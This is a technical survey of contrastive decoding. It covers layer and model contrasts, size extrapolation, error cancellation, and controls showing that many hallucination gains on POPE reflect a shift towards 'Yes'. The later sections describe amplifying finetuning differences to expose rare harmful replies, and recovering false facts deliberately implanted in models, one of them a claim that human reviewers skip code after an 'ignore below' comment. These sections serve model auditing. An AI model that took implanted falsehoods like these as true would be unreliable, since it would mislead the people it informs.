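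What a size contrast amplifies depends on what the larger model does differently. Chuang and colleagues subtracted LLaMA-7B from LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and the subtraction raised the share of such replies from 38% to 63%. Truthful answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, because a refusal counts as truthful, while informative answers fell from 69% to 45%. They suspect that the larger model follows instructions better, so the contrast amplified its use of the suggested reply. A reader who saw only the truthfulness score could mistake the rise for a sign that the contrast had brought out more knowledge.

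On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same subtraction lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 28.4%. Some smaller reference models reduced accuracy less, but most of the resulting scores were no higher than those from ordinary decoding.

### Two layers of one model

DoLa, the method of Chuang and colleagues, avoids the problem of separately trained weights by contrasting two layers of the same model. The treatment follows from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Write $h_M$ for the stream after layer $M$ and $o_l$ for what layer $l$ adds. The stream after the last layer, $N$, is

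$$h_N=h_M+\sum_{l=M+1}^{N}o_l$$

When both readouts go through the same final normalisation, applying the vocabulary head to $h_M$ gives the scores the network would produce if every later layer added nothing. The treatment is the presence of all later layers together, and the contrast is their total effect on the scores.

This is an extreme intervention. In training, the vocabulary head learns to convert the final layer's vectors into scores, and an early layer's vectors may not be in a form that it can convert. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee et al., 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions by measuring entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Entropy averaged 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for DoLa's early layers. The early readout was therefore almost uniform, since the maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens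 is 11.76. The early readout's top 25 tokens and the full model's top 25 had an average of only 0.43 tokens in common.

If the reference pass gives every token the same probability, the contrast subtracts the same amount from every token's score and leaves the main pass's ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues had already noted this special case. When the reference is an early layer, the contrast can change the ranking less as that layer's distribution gets flatter.

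Yu and colleagues instead skip a few layers in the middle of the network and run the rest as usual. They choose the layers whose removal most lowers the model's score on TruthfulQA validation questions. The output still has its normal form, with an entropy of 2.27 and 15.5 of the top 25 tokens in common with the full model.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Ordinary decoding | Early layer subtracted (DoLa) | Model with skipped layers subtracted |
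|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |

The largest gain by far is on TruthfulQA, the benchmark used to choose the layers. Most of that gain comes from the model answering more often, since informative answers rose from 42% to 85% and truthful ones only from 89% to 93%. The gain on the two tests of factual recall is about half a point. A better-formed reference pass made the contrast much more effective at changing the model's answers, but it hardly helped the model recall facts.

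An ablation by Chuang and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea that DoLa works by cancelling a prediction formed before later layers add factual information. They subtracted the readout of the embedding layer, which depends only on the latest token because no transformer layer has processed it. This raised LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA score for the probability placed on true answers from 40.6 to 61.7, compared with 63.8 for the full method. About half of the full method's improvement depended on leaving out a final softmax when scoring the multiple-choice answers; with the softmax, it scored 52.2. The choice of layer mattered more on FACTOR, which tests longer passages. On FACTOR's news questions, using randomly chosen layers lowered LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 61.1% to 53.8%, while DoLa raised it to 62.5%.

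DoLa also changes the intervention from token to token, because it subtracts whichever candidate layer differs most from the last one. In LLaMA-7B, the embedding layer differed most for 76% of ordinary tokens but 36% of tokens in names. An average of DoLa's contrasts therefore mixes the effects of different interventions, each of which DoLa selected for its large effect. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to select the layer and reports results at least as good as DoLa's on TruthfulQA and FACTOR.

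*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a later method that extrapolates token probabilities past the last layer. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* contrasts shallow and deep features from the part of the model that processes images. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every layer but blocks attention to punctuation in the early layers and to meaningful words in the middle ones. With this attention blocked, the model answers "Sumo" instead of "Baseball" when asked for the most popular sport in Japan. This reference pass still runs the last layers, so it avoids the problem of unreadable vectors, and its treatment is the loss of access to certain tokens.

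### Confident errors also form in late layers

DoLa relies on the idea that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that confident errors emerge there too. For answers that Mistral-7B gave with a final confidence of at least 95%, they applied the vocabulary head to every layer and measured the margin between the two highest-scoring tokens. For both right and wrong answers, the margin stayed at or below 0.3 for about the first 85% of the layers, then passed 4 within three layers. Selecting only confident answers ensures that both groups end with large margins, but not that the margins grow in the same layers. A contrast between late and early layers would therefore amplify both kinds of answer.

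When the answer was wrong, the correct token was rarely a close second. In over 35% of these cases it ranked below fiftieth, too low for any plausible contrast strength to move it to first place.

In a test on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa reduced confident errors by 8.3%, from 324 to 297, while keeping 97% of the correct answers. The plausibility constraint may partly explain the small effect, because it lets the contrast change a confident answer only at its less certain tokens.

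### Extrapolating to a larger model

For models of different sizes, Chang and colleagues propose a reason why adding the contrast to the main pass should improve an answer. They assume that each token's logit follows a straight line as the logarithm of the model's size increases. Their score is $m_w-r_w/T$, where $T$ is the reference model's temperature and is greater than 1. Apart from the overall scale, this is the usual formula with strength $\alpha=1/(T-1)$. Going from the reference model to the main model covers a certain distance along the line, and adding $\alpha$ times the contrast continues for $\alpha$ times that distance. If the models have sizes $s_r$ and $s_m$, the usual formula gives the logit of a hypothetical model of size

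$$s_h=s_m\left(\frac{s_m}{s_r}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Chang and colleagues used Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters. By this formula, a strength of 1 imitates a model with about 680 billion parameters, and a strength of 0.5 imitates one with nearly 70 billion.

At a strength of about 0.12, the formula gives a size of 12 billion parameters, so the combined scores should match those of the real Pythia model of that size. This prediction can be tested, and it doesn't follow from the causal reading.

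The account also implies that a larger size gap should help, because it gives a longer stretch of the line to extrapolate from. It implies too that both models should come from the same family. Otherwise, the small model's training data might make it favour "Biden" over "Trump" more than the large model does, and the subtraction would push the output towards "Trump" even where "Biden" is correct.

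Chang and colleagues attribute "obvious blindness" to linear extrapolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin of "Invertebrates" over "Bees" is −6 in the small model and −2 in the large one. Extrapolating in a straight line with a strength of 1 gives +2, so "Invertebrates" ranks above "Bees". In real models the margin might level off at −1, because "Bees" remains the better answer however large the model is. The measured effect of +4 is correct in both cases, but the extrapolation wrongly assumes that the margin will keep rising at the same rate.

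An alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, uses models of intermediate sizes to fit a curve that levels off as model size grows. It then finetunes the small model so that subtracting its output from the large model's yields the value that the curve approaches. On two datasets, the method made the 6.9-billion-parameter model about as good as the 12-billion-parameter one, or better, at predicting the text. But the contrast no longer measures how two sizes of model differ, because the finetuning trains the small model to produce the desired correction.

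### Cancelling errors that the models share

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, begin with errors instead of sizes. They compare each model with an ideal one whose logit is $L^*$. The main pass gives $m=L^*+\delta_m$ and the reference pass $r=L^*+\delta_r$, where each $\delta$ is an error. Contrastive decoding then gives

$$m+\alpha(m-r)=L^*+(1+\alpha)\,\delta_m-\alpha\,\delta_r$$

Suppose that the reference model makes the same errors but $k$ times as large, so that $\delta_r=k\delta_m$ with $k$ above 1. The remaining error is

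$$[1-\alpha(k-1)]\,\delta_m$$

If $k=2$, a strength of 0.5 halves the error and a strength of 1 removes it. A strength above 2 overshoots so far that the scores are worse than without the correction.

If the errors are independent, nothing cancels. Write $\epsilon^2$ for the variance of the main pass's error, which measures how large the error typically is. After the contrast, the variance is

$$(1+\alpha)^2\epsilon^2+\alpha^2k^2\epsilon^2$$

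For $k=2$ and a strength of $\alpha=0.5$, this is 3.25 times the original variance. Real pairs of models probably fall between the two cases. A correlation of $\rho$ between the errors subtracts $2\rho\alpha(1+\alpha)k\,\epsilon^2$ from the variance. With the same $k$ and $\alpha$, the contrast helps only if the correlation is above 0.75.

This derivation counts against the claim that the contrast isolates knowledge. Since $m-r=\delta_m-\delta_r$, the ideal logit cancels, leaving only the difference between the two errors. The contrast improves the answer because it shows the direction of the main pass's error.

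When the errors are perfectly correlated, the reference model, the main model and the ideal one lie on a straight line, as in the account by Chang and colleagues. For choosing a reference model, however, Chang and colleagues favour a large gap between it and the main model, while Tao and colleagues argue that similar errors can matter more.

To test this, Tao and colleagues finetuned four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on questions in Chinese about law, mathematics and logic. They saved a copy halfway through training. They then built a stronger model by moving the final weights slightly further in the direction they had moved since the halfway copy. With this extrapolated model as the main pass, they compared three reference models:

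- The fully finetuned model, the closest of the three, gave the best accuracy in every task.
- The halfway copy often added little to what the extrapolated model achieved alone.
- The initial model, from before finetuning, often lowered accuracy below that of the finetuned model, especially in mathematics.

With the closest reference, average accuracy was 1.0 to 3.9 points higher than for the finetuned models, including the gain from extrapolating the weights. These results support the idea of shared errors for models finetuned on little data, though accuracy is only indirect evidence of how the errors correlate. The trigram model that Li and colleagues tried also fits, because it makes many mistakes but few of the kind a large model makes. All these pairs have a total effect, and its definition gives no reason to prefer one reference over another.

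### Training as the treatment

The initial model is the right reference for measuring what finetuning changed, although it was a poor one for improving answers. The finetuned model starts from the initial model's weights, and the researcher knows which documents it was then trained on. LoRA, a common finetuning method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones, so the two passes differ only in whether the added weights are present. In the Maria example, this compares Maria before and after a course instead of comparing her with her sister.

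The contrast measures the effect of the whole training run, including the claims in the documents, their style, how often they repeat a phrase and how long training lasted.

Some methods use the model with additional training for the reference pass. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) describes ICD, which finetunes a copy of a model to hallucinate and subtracts that copy's scores. Other methods amplify the change made by training to inspect it, which Aranguri and McGrath (2025) call model diff amplification. According to Brzozowski and colleagues, Aranguri and McGrath give a model ordinary user messages, sample from the amplified scores and count the harmful replies. This can expose behaviour too rare to find by normal testing.

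Suppose, for example, that the finetuned model starts a harmful reply 1% of the time and the base model 0.1% of the time. If the relative probabilities of all other replies stay the same, a strength of 1 raises the odds of a harmful reply to about $0.01^2/0.001=0.1$, a rate of 9%. A tester would then need far fewer samples to see a harmful reply, but users of the finetuned model would still get one only 1% of the time.

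### Recovering facts that researchers implanted

Brzozowski and colleagues use the same arithmetic in Contrastive Decoding Diffing, a method for finding out what a model has learned without knowing the topic beforehand. They leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, so that the model continues the text it receives. That text is either empty or one of the words "The", "In", "A" or "It". The base model has no strong preference for how to continue such a vague opening, so finetuning can determine the topic. The method applies the contrast at every token, with a strength of 1 and a plausibility threshold of 0.1.

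A language model summarises the 50 texts, ten for each opening, in one description of the training material, and a grader scores the description from 1 to 5. Identifying the topic earns a 2. A 4 requires at least two specific details from the implanted facts, such as names or numbers, and a 5 requires at least five.

The models in the main test had learned false claims from synthetic documents on five topics:

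- Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F and use butter straight from the freezer.
- Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 12 to 0 for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS.
- Programmers commonly write "ignore below" in their code, and human reviewers then tend to skip what follows.
- Kansas voters approved an amendment removing protections for abortion rights by 52% to 48%. In reality, they rejected it.
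- Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and becomes stronger.

Four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters were each finetuned separately on five topics, and each of the 20 finetuned models was paired with its base. The mean score was at least 4 for 16 pairs. Three of the other four pairs involved the largest model, Qwen3-32B. An earlier method that reads the models' internal vectors averaged 2.4. When a different language model wrote the descriptions, all 20 pairs scored at least 4 on average, so the scores depend partly on how well the model writing the descriptions picks out details.

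The researchers also varied the strength and the threshold for two of the models. These are the mean scores over the five topics:

| | Gemma-3-1B, threshold 0.1 | Gemma-3-1B, no threshold | Qwen3-32B, threshold 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 3.71 | 2.84 | 1.82 | 3.13 |
| Strength 1 | 4.31 | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.96 |
| Strength 2 | 4.44 | 3.02 | 4.11 | 4.36 |

At the default settings, the contrast added 0.6 points for the small model and 1.7 for the large one. Gemma's outputs reflected much of its training with the vague openings alone. For Qwen3-32B, part of the contrast's apparent benefit comes from offsetting a loss caused by the threshold. Without a threshold, ordinary sampling scored 3.13, and a contrast strength of 1 added only 0.8. The plausibility constraint can exclude tokens that finetuning made more likely but still improbable, and these may be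 the ones an investigator wants to see.

The method also worked on ten models finetuned on existing datasets of reasoning problems, where it recovered prompt templates and made-up words from the training examples. But the descriptions missed step-by-step reasoning in three of the five cases where the training data contained it, so something absent from the output may still have been in the training data.

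### An expert the documents invented

Brzozowski and colleagues also counted how often the fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez appears in the training documents, which Claude Sonnet wrote, and in 200 texts per topic generated with the contrast.

| Topic | Training documents that name her (%) | Generated texts that name her (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | 56.0 | 48.0 |
| "Ignore below" | 52.9 | 35.5 |
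| Roman concrete | 43.2 | 13.5 |
| Kansas vote | 24.6 | 25.0 |
| Cake baking | 0.5 | 49.0 |

In four topics, she appears about as often in the generated texts as in the documents, or less often, but in the baking topic she appears 98 times as often in the generated texts. A faulty search is unlikely to be the cause, because the same search found Dr. Marina Castelletti, a character from the implanted story about Roman concrete, in 98.9% of the documents on that topic and in none of the documents on other topics.

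One model wrote the documents and another then expanded the collection, so Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that the name Rodriguez may have entered in a later version that the search did not cover. They could not confirm this from the published files. Amplification can also turn a rare name into a common one, as it did with the rare harmful reply, but amplification was equally strong in the four topics where nothing similar happened. Whatever the cause, the frequency of a name in the generated texts is not a reliable estimate of its frequency in the training data.

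Other habits of the generator also appeared. The figure 47% was in the outputs for three unrelated topics, and words such as "groundbreaking" were in the outputs for all five. Subtracting a base model from its finetuned copy therefore recovers what training changed, whether or not anyone intended the change. It recovered both the planned falsehood about the 12–0 vote and the accidental one about Rodriguez. This does not settle whether a falsehood that a model has learned counts as knowledge. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the summarising model called the training documents fabricated or fictional, based on contradictions between the texts, such as one author being an expert in both cooking and medieval studies.

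## Control experiments on whether the difference carries information

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) wrote programs that do well on VQA-CP, a test about pictures, without looking at any of the pictures. Counterfactual VQA made its largest gains on this dataset. Teney and colleagues noticed that the answer frequencies in the dataset's training and test sets are roughly inverse, so where most training answers are "yes", most test answers are "no".

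One of their programs identifies a question's type from its first few words, then picks an answer at random, favoring answers that were rarer in training. It answered 83.25% of the yes/no questions in the test set correctly, more than any published method in their comparison. On questions held out from the training set, where answer frequencies are not inverted as they are in the test set, it answered 55.36% of the yes/no questions correctly.

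| Accuracy on VQA-CP (%) | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test | All, held out from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, training frequencies | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
| Ordinary trained model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| The same model with its first choice forbidden | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
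| Model trained with random pictures added | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |

Forbidding a model's first choice is a crude way to subtract its prior. Doing so nearly doubled the yes/no score but halved accuracy on held-out questions. For the last row, the researchers trained the model on extra copies of the questions paired with random pictures, and penalised it for answering those copies correctly. Its overall test accuracy was 55.37%, about the same as Counterfactual VQA's 55.05%, but its accuracy on the held-out questions fell by more than ten points.

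Teney and colleagues did not test Counterfactual VQA, so nobody knows how much of its yes/no gain depends on the inverted frequencies. Researchers usually retrain a method on VQA v2 to show that it still works on ordinary data, but this doesn't answer the question because the answers there are more evenly balanced, which leaves less of a prior to invert. The "other" questions are better evidence because they have too many possible answers for guessing to work. The subtraction step in Counterfactual VQA added 3.65 points on these questions.

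### A shift towards "Yes"

POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, allows a similar shortcut. The right answer is "Yes" for half the questions, but LLaVA-1.5-7B outputs "Yes" only about 40% of the time on COCO photographs. A change that raises the share of "Yes" answers therefore has a good chance of correcting an error.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared contrastive decoding with two controls that need no second pass. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on two parts of POPE. SID's reference pass keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention.

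| | COCO, random objects: accuracy (%) | "Yes" (%) | GQA, co-occurring objects: accuracy (%) | "Yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 53.9 |
| Noised image | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| SID | 87.9 | 42.4 | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| Added prompt | 87.6 | 40.2 | 80.5 | 55.9 |
| Close calls changed to "Yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

All four changes improved results on the COCO questions, where the model answered "Yes" too rarely, and worsened them on the GQA questions, where it already answered "Yes" too often. The rule for close calls helped most on COCO.

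The reference passes explain the direction of the shift. Given only the noised COCO photographs, the model answered "Yes" to 28.2% of the questions instead of 39.2%. Subtracting a pass that leans towards "No" moves the answer towards "Yes". Yin and colleagues think the noise hides objects. In one example, the model counted four uncut fruits in a clean photograph, then three, two and none as the noise increased. The method's usual explanation requires the model to hallucinate more objects in the noised pass, but here it missed more real ones.

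POPE accuracy alone can't distinguish a useful contrast from a general preference for "Yes". The controls don't prove that the contrast contains only that preference, since two methods can reach the same accuracy by correcting different questions.

### Greedy decoding as the baseline

Another part of the reported gains comes from comparing contrastive decoding with random sampling. When asked about a mobile phone that isn't in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling gets this question wrong about once in eleven runs, while greedy decoding always gets it right. Sampling with the plausibility constraint also always gets it right, because the constraint removes "Yes" for being less than a tenth as likely as "No".

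Yin and colleagues therefore applied the constraint to sampling without any contrast. On the GQA questions about random objects, this raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%. Adding a contrast gave 84.9% for SID, 85.2% for the misleading instruction and 86.6% for the noised image. Greedy decoding scored 89.4% on these questions, so the constraint alone closed less than a third of the gap from plain sampling. They describe the constraint as turning sampling into greedy search, which overstates its effect at the usual threshold of 0.1.

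Changing the baseline can erase a result. CausalMM gained four to five points over sampling, but ordinary greedy decoding did about as well without an extra pass. Averaged over POPE's three image collections, the greedy scores that Yin and colleagues report for the same model are 88.4% on random objects, 85.0% on common ones and 81.1% on co-occurring ones, compared with 88.8%, 85.1% and 80.4% for CausalMM. The two sets of figures are comparable because Yin and colleagues' sampling scores are within a point of CausalMM's baseline.

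Bendre and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on image captions, using LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models. They counted captions that mention at least one object not in the picture.

| Captions with an absent object (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Noised image, with the constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID, with the constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
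| Constraint without a contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The fairest comparison is with the fourth row, which has the same constraint and random sampling but no contrast. It beat the contrast in five of six cases, all except SID on LLaVA-1.5, so the contrast usually made captions worse.

Sampling does not explain the poor results either. When Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with the noised image and to 24.9% with SID. Their percentages are lower than those of Bendre and colleagues, so results should be compared only within each study.

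### Where the contrast arises in the network

Bendre and colleagues measured whether the contrast differs between right and wrong answers, which benchmark scores do not show. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. They applied the vocabulary head after every layer of both passes and recorded the margin of "Yes" over "No". The difference between the two margins is the contrast at that layer. They then examined the model's "Yes" answers. In the noised-image experiment, 3,453 of these were correct and 257 were hallucinations of an absent object.

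They also trained two probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's vectors. One predicted whether the object was in the picture, and the other predicted hallucination. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The object probe reached 0.958 by layer 8, and the hallucination probe reached 0.970 by layer 12. The network therefore contains the information a selective correction would need.

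For hallucinated answers, the average contrast with the noised image stayed near zero through layer 12, rose to a peak of 17.88 in layer 19, and fell to 3.32 at the output. A positive value favours "Yes", which was the wrong answer to these questions, so the contrast strengthened the wrong answer.

Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that the late peak is suggestive, not decisive, evidence that the contrast misses the relevant information, because a contribution from layer 19 can depend on what earlier layers computed. The size of the peak is also uncertain because the vocabulary head is trained to read only the final layer. This problem doesn't arise at the output, where the sign of the margin matched the model's recorded answer for at least 8,998 of the 9,000 questions.

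### Whether the contrast separates right from wrong answers

A contrast that corrects hallucinations should push the model away from "Yes" more strongly when the object is absent. Bendre and colleagues ranked the "Yes" answers by how strongly the contrast pushed against them and calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a random hallucination ranks above a random correct answer.

| Output layer, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Noised image | Misleading instruction | SID |
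|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for hallucinated against correct answers | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.49–0.55 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Average contrast, hallucinated answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average contrast, correct answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Hallucinations pushed further towards "Yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |
| AUC for object presence in the reference pass | 0.777 | 0.940 | 0.799 |

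For the noised image, the result is indistinguishable from chance. The other two contrasts contain some information about which answers are wrong, but not in a form that the decoding formula can use well. SID pushes both hallucinations and correct answers towards "Yes", but it pushes hallucinations less strongly. The misleading instruction pushes hallucinations in the right direction, but only by 0.17, while the model's median margin on these questions is 3.16.

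A result near chance could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a selective signal. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an oracle, an artificial contrast that opposes "Yes" more strongly the lower the probe's estimate that the object is present. Its AUC was between 0.885 and 0.889. They also added small amounts of a selective signal to each real contrast until the test detected it. For the noised-image contrast, which has an average size of 3.64, a signal of 0.15 was enough, so the test would have detected a selective component one twenty-fourth the size of the contrast.

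SID's 0.691 isn't negligible, since it is about halfway between chance and the oracle's score. Bendre and colleagues call the relationship too weak to be useful, partly because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variance in SID's contrast. But that figure is low partly because hallucinations are rare, at about 7% of the "Yes" answers. If hallucinated and correct "Yes" answers were equally common and differed by the same amount, hallucination could explain up to about 11% of the variance.

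### Information that both passes contain

The last row of the table suggests why the contrasts do so poorly. A probe can still detect from the reference pass whether the object is present, and Bendre and colleagues argue that this information mostly cancels in the subtraction. Let $P$ be 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. If its presence adds $a$ to the margin in the main pass and $b$ in the reference pass, the contrast contains

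$$(a-b)\,P$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, they cancel in the subtraction. This plausibly explains the result for the misleading instruction, where both passes receive the intact photograph and the probe's AUC is 0.940 in the reference pass. The treatment is the instruction, so the contrast measures the instruction's effect, and there is no reason to expect it to contain information about the picture.

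The argument is weaker for the noised image and SID. A probe measures how well one can read the object's presence from a layer's vectors, not how much its presence changes the answer. If the object's presence adds 4 to the main margin and 1 to the reference margin, subtracting the two leaves three quarters of the signal, even though a probe might detect the object in both passes.

### Replacing the contrast with a constant

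If the contrast carries useful information about individual questions, replacing it with the same number for every question should lower accuracy. Bendre and colleagues tried this with each contrast's average and also searched for the constant that gave the highest accuracy.

| POPE accuracy on COCO (%) | Noised image | Misleading instruction | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no contrast | 85.49 | 85.47 | 85.47 |
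| Actual contrast | 85.04 | 85.04 | 85.89 |
| The contrast's average, for every question | 86.48 | 84.93 | 86.43 |
| Best constant | 86.86 | 86.89 | 86.89 |

Adding 0.84 to every margin gave 86.86%, better than greedy decoding and all three contrasts. The researchers chose this constant on the same questions they used to score it, which gives it an advantage. The averages don't have this advantage, but for the noised image and SID, the average still did better than the actual contrast. The variation between questions therefore made these two methods less accurate.

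This comparison covers all 9,000 questions, while the AUC test includes only the "Yes" answers, of which 257 were wrong. Of the 4,500 questions about objects that are present, the model correctly answered "Yes" to 3,453 and wrongly answered "No" to 1,047. The AUC test therefore excludes about four fifths of the model's errors.

The experiment does not test the contrast combined with a constant. SID raises the margin by 3.11 for correct "Yes" answers and by 1.61 for hallucinated ones. Subtracting 2.36 from both would leave changes of +0.75 and −0.75, so the margin would rise for correct "Yes" answers and fall for hallucinated ones. Whether this would raise overall accuracy also depends on the "No" answers. But a contrast can contain useful information that the decoder fails to use because the offset is wrong.

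### Replacing the contrast with noise

For captions, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. They kept the plausibility constraint and averaged results over three runs with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 57.2% with the noised-image contrast to 51.4% with random numbers. For SID, the share was 51.8% with the original contrast and 51.5% with random numbers.

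They conclude that the contrast carries no information specific to hallucination. The results for the noised image support a slightly different conclusion. The random numbers had a standard deviation of only 0.38, so they usually changed the choice between tokens very little, and the score was close to the 53.4% for the constraint without a contrast. If the real contrast were equivalent to this noise, it should have scored about the same, but it scored about six points worse. Its values must therefore have a pattern that random numbers lack, even if that pattern makes captions worse.

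Bendre and colleagues also compared the contrasts of real and hallucinated objects in the captions. Hallucinated objects had positive contrasts more often than negative ones for every method and model, but these counts depend on the arbitrary zero point of a single token's logit contrast. SID's average contrast was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones in all three models, for example 0.85 against 0.27 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the noised image, the average was lower for real objects in all three. These averages come from different places in different captions, so they only roughly indicate what happens when a real and an absent object are candidates for the same position.

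### An effect that doesn't depend on the truth

Bendre and colleagues conclude that these methods change decoding behaviour without reducing hallucination. Their evidence supports this well for the noised image, but less well for the other two contrasts, because both separate hallucinated from correct answers better than chance. They also acknowledge that the layer analysis covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark.

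The result is also compatible with the causal reading. On the hallucinated answers, the clean photograph raised the margin of "Yes" by an average of 3.32 compared with the noised one, which multiplies the odds by about 28. The photograph had a large effect, even though it favoured the wrong answer. A picture of a dining table might make the model more confident that there is a chair, whether or not there is one.

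The experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that hallucinations come from the language prior. If the wording alone produced them, making the photograph less clear should leave the answer at "Yes" or strengthen it. But adding noise lowered the margin for almost all of these questions. Choosing questions with a "Yes" answer exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because it favours cases where the clean photograph happened to give a high margin.

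The contrast varies from question to question, even though a constant can replace it. The noised-image contrast averaged 1.23 overall and about 3.6 on the questions that the model answered with "Yes". If the first figure covers all 9,000 questions, the average for the "No" answers must be about −0.4. So the photograph tends to push the model towards the answer it gives, and this kind of contrast reflects how the model interpreted the picture, including its mistakes.

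### Gains under greedy decoding

In *ASCD*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) report improvements that do not depend on sampling. In the main pass, they strengthen attention in 32 heads that normally favour text over the picture. In the reference pass, they weaken attention to the parts of the picture that receive the most. The table shows their results with greedy decoding, including their reruns of two older methods.

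| Greedy decoding | Captions with an absent object (%): LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Phi2-SigLIP | POPE accuracy (%): LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Phi2-SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 53.2 | 31.6 | 29.0 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 87.2 |
| Noised image | 56.8 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| Misleading instruction | 52.8 | 32.8 | 33.4 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| ASCD | 35.6 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 87.8 |

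The paper does not cite Yin and colleagues, but its reruns support much of their argument. Contrasting with the noised image made captions worse in all three models, and the older methods improved POPE accuracy only in LLaVA-NeXT. ASCD improved on greedy decoding in all these tests and in two further models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL, so the choice of baseline can't explain its gains.

The POPE gain may still be another shift towards "Yes". For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper's accuracy and F1 scores, with "Yes" as the positive class for F1, imply that ASCD raised the share of real objects the model recognised from about 77% to 84%, and the share of absent objects it said were present from about 6% to 11%. ASCD's accuracy of 86.5% is slightly below the 86.9% that Bendre and colleagues reached with a constant, starting from almost the same greedy score.

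The caption results are stronger because a preference for "Yes" has no role in writing a caption. But a model could mention fewer absent objects by mentioning fewer objects overall, so the result would be more convincing with a count of the real objects the captions mention.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the subtraction. Let $m$ be the score of the original main pass, $p$ the score of the main pass with altered attention, and $n$ that of the reference pass. ASCD computes

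$$(1+\alpha)\,p-\alpha\, n=m+(p-m)+\alpha\,(p-n)$$

The middle term is the effect of altering the main pass, and only the last term is a contrast. Running the altered main pass alone, with $\alpha=0$, would separate them. Wang, Aniri and colleagues did compare the chosen heads with 32 random ones, and the chosen parts of the picture with the same number of random parts. The targeted changes worked better in both cases, so the improvement doesn't come merely from disturbing the network.

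The 2025 version of *ASCD* also attributed the older methods' success largely to shifts in attention from the picture to the text, "rather than to the logit-subtraction step alone". The 2026 version omits this sentence. In the older methods, the noise or misleading instruction alters attention in the reference pass, while the main pass runs as usual. The altered attention can therefore affect the answer only through the subtraction, so the two explanations are compatible.

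### A newer test with several objects

Besides their test with five objects, Chen and colleagues repeated the POPE test. They report two error rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which distinguish better recognition from a preference for "Yes". Adding a constant that favours "Yes" makes the model affirm a larger share of both real and absent objects. AvisC, whose reference pass keeps only the parts of the picture that receive unusually high attention, raised the share of real objects recognised and lowered the share of absent objects affirmed.

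| POPE on COCO (%) | Real objects recognised | Absent objects affirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4 | 8.1 | 83.1 |
| Noised image | 76.6 | 10.4 | 83.1 |
| Misleading instruction | 72.9 | 7.0 | 82.9 |
| SID | 78.3 | 8.9 | 84.7 |
| AvisC | 76.0 | 7.0 | 84.5 |
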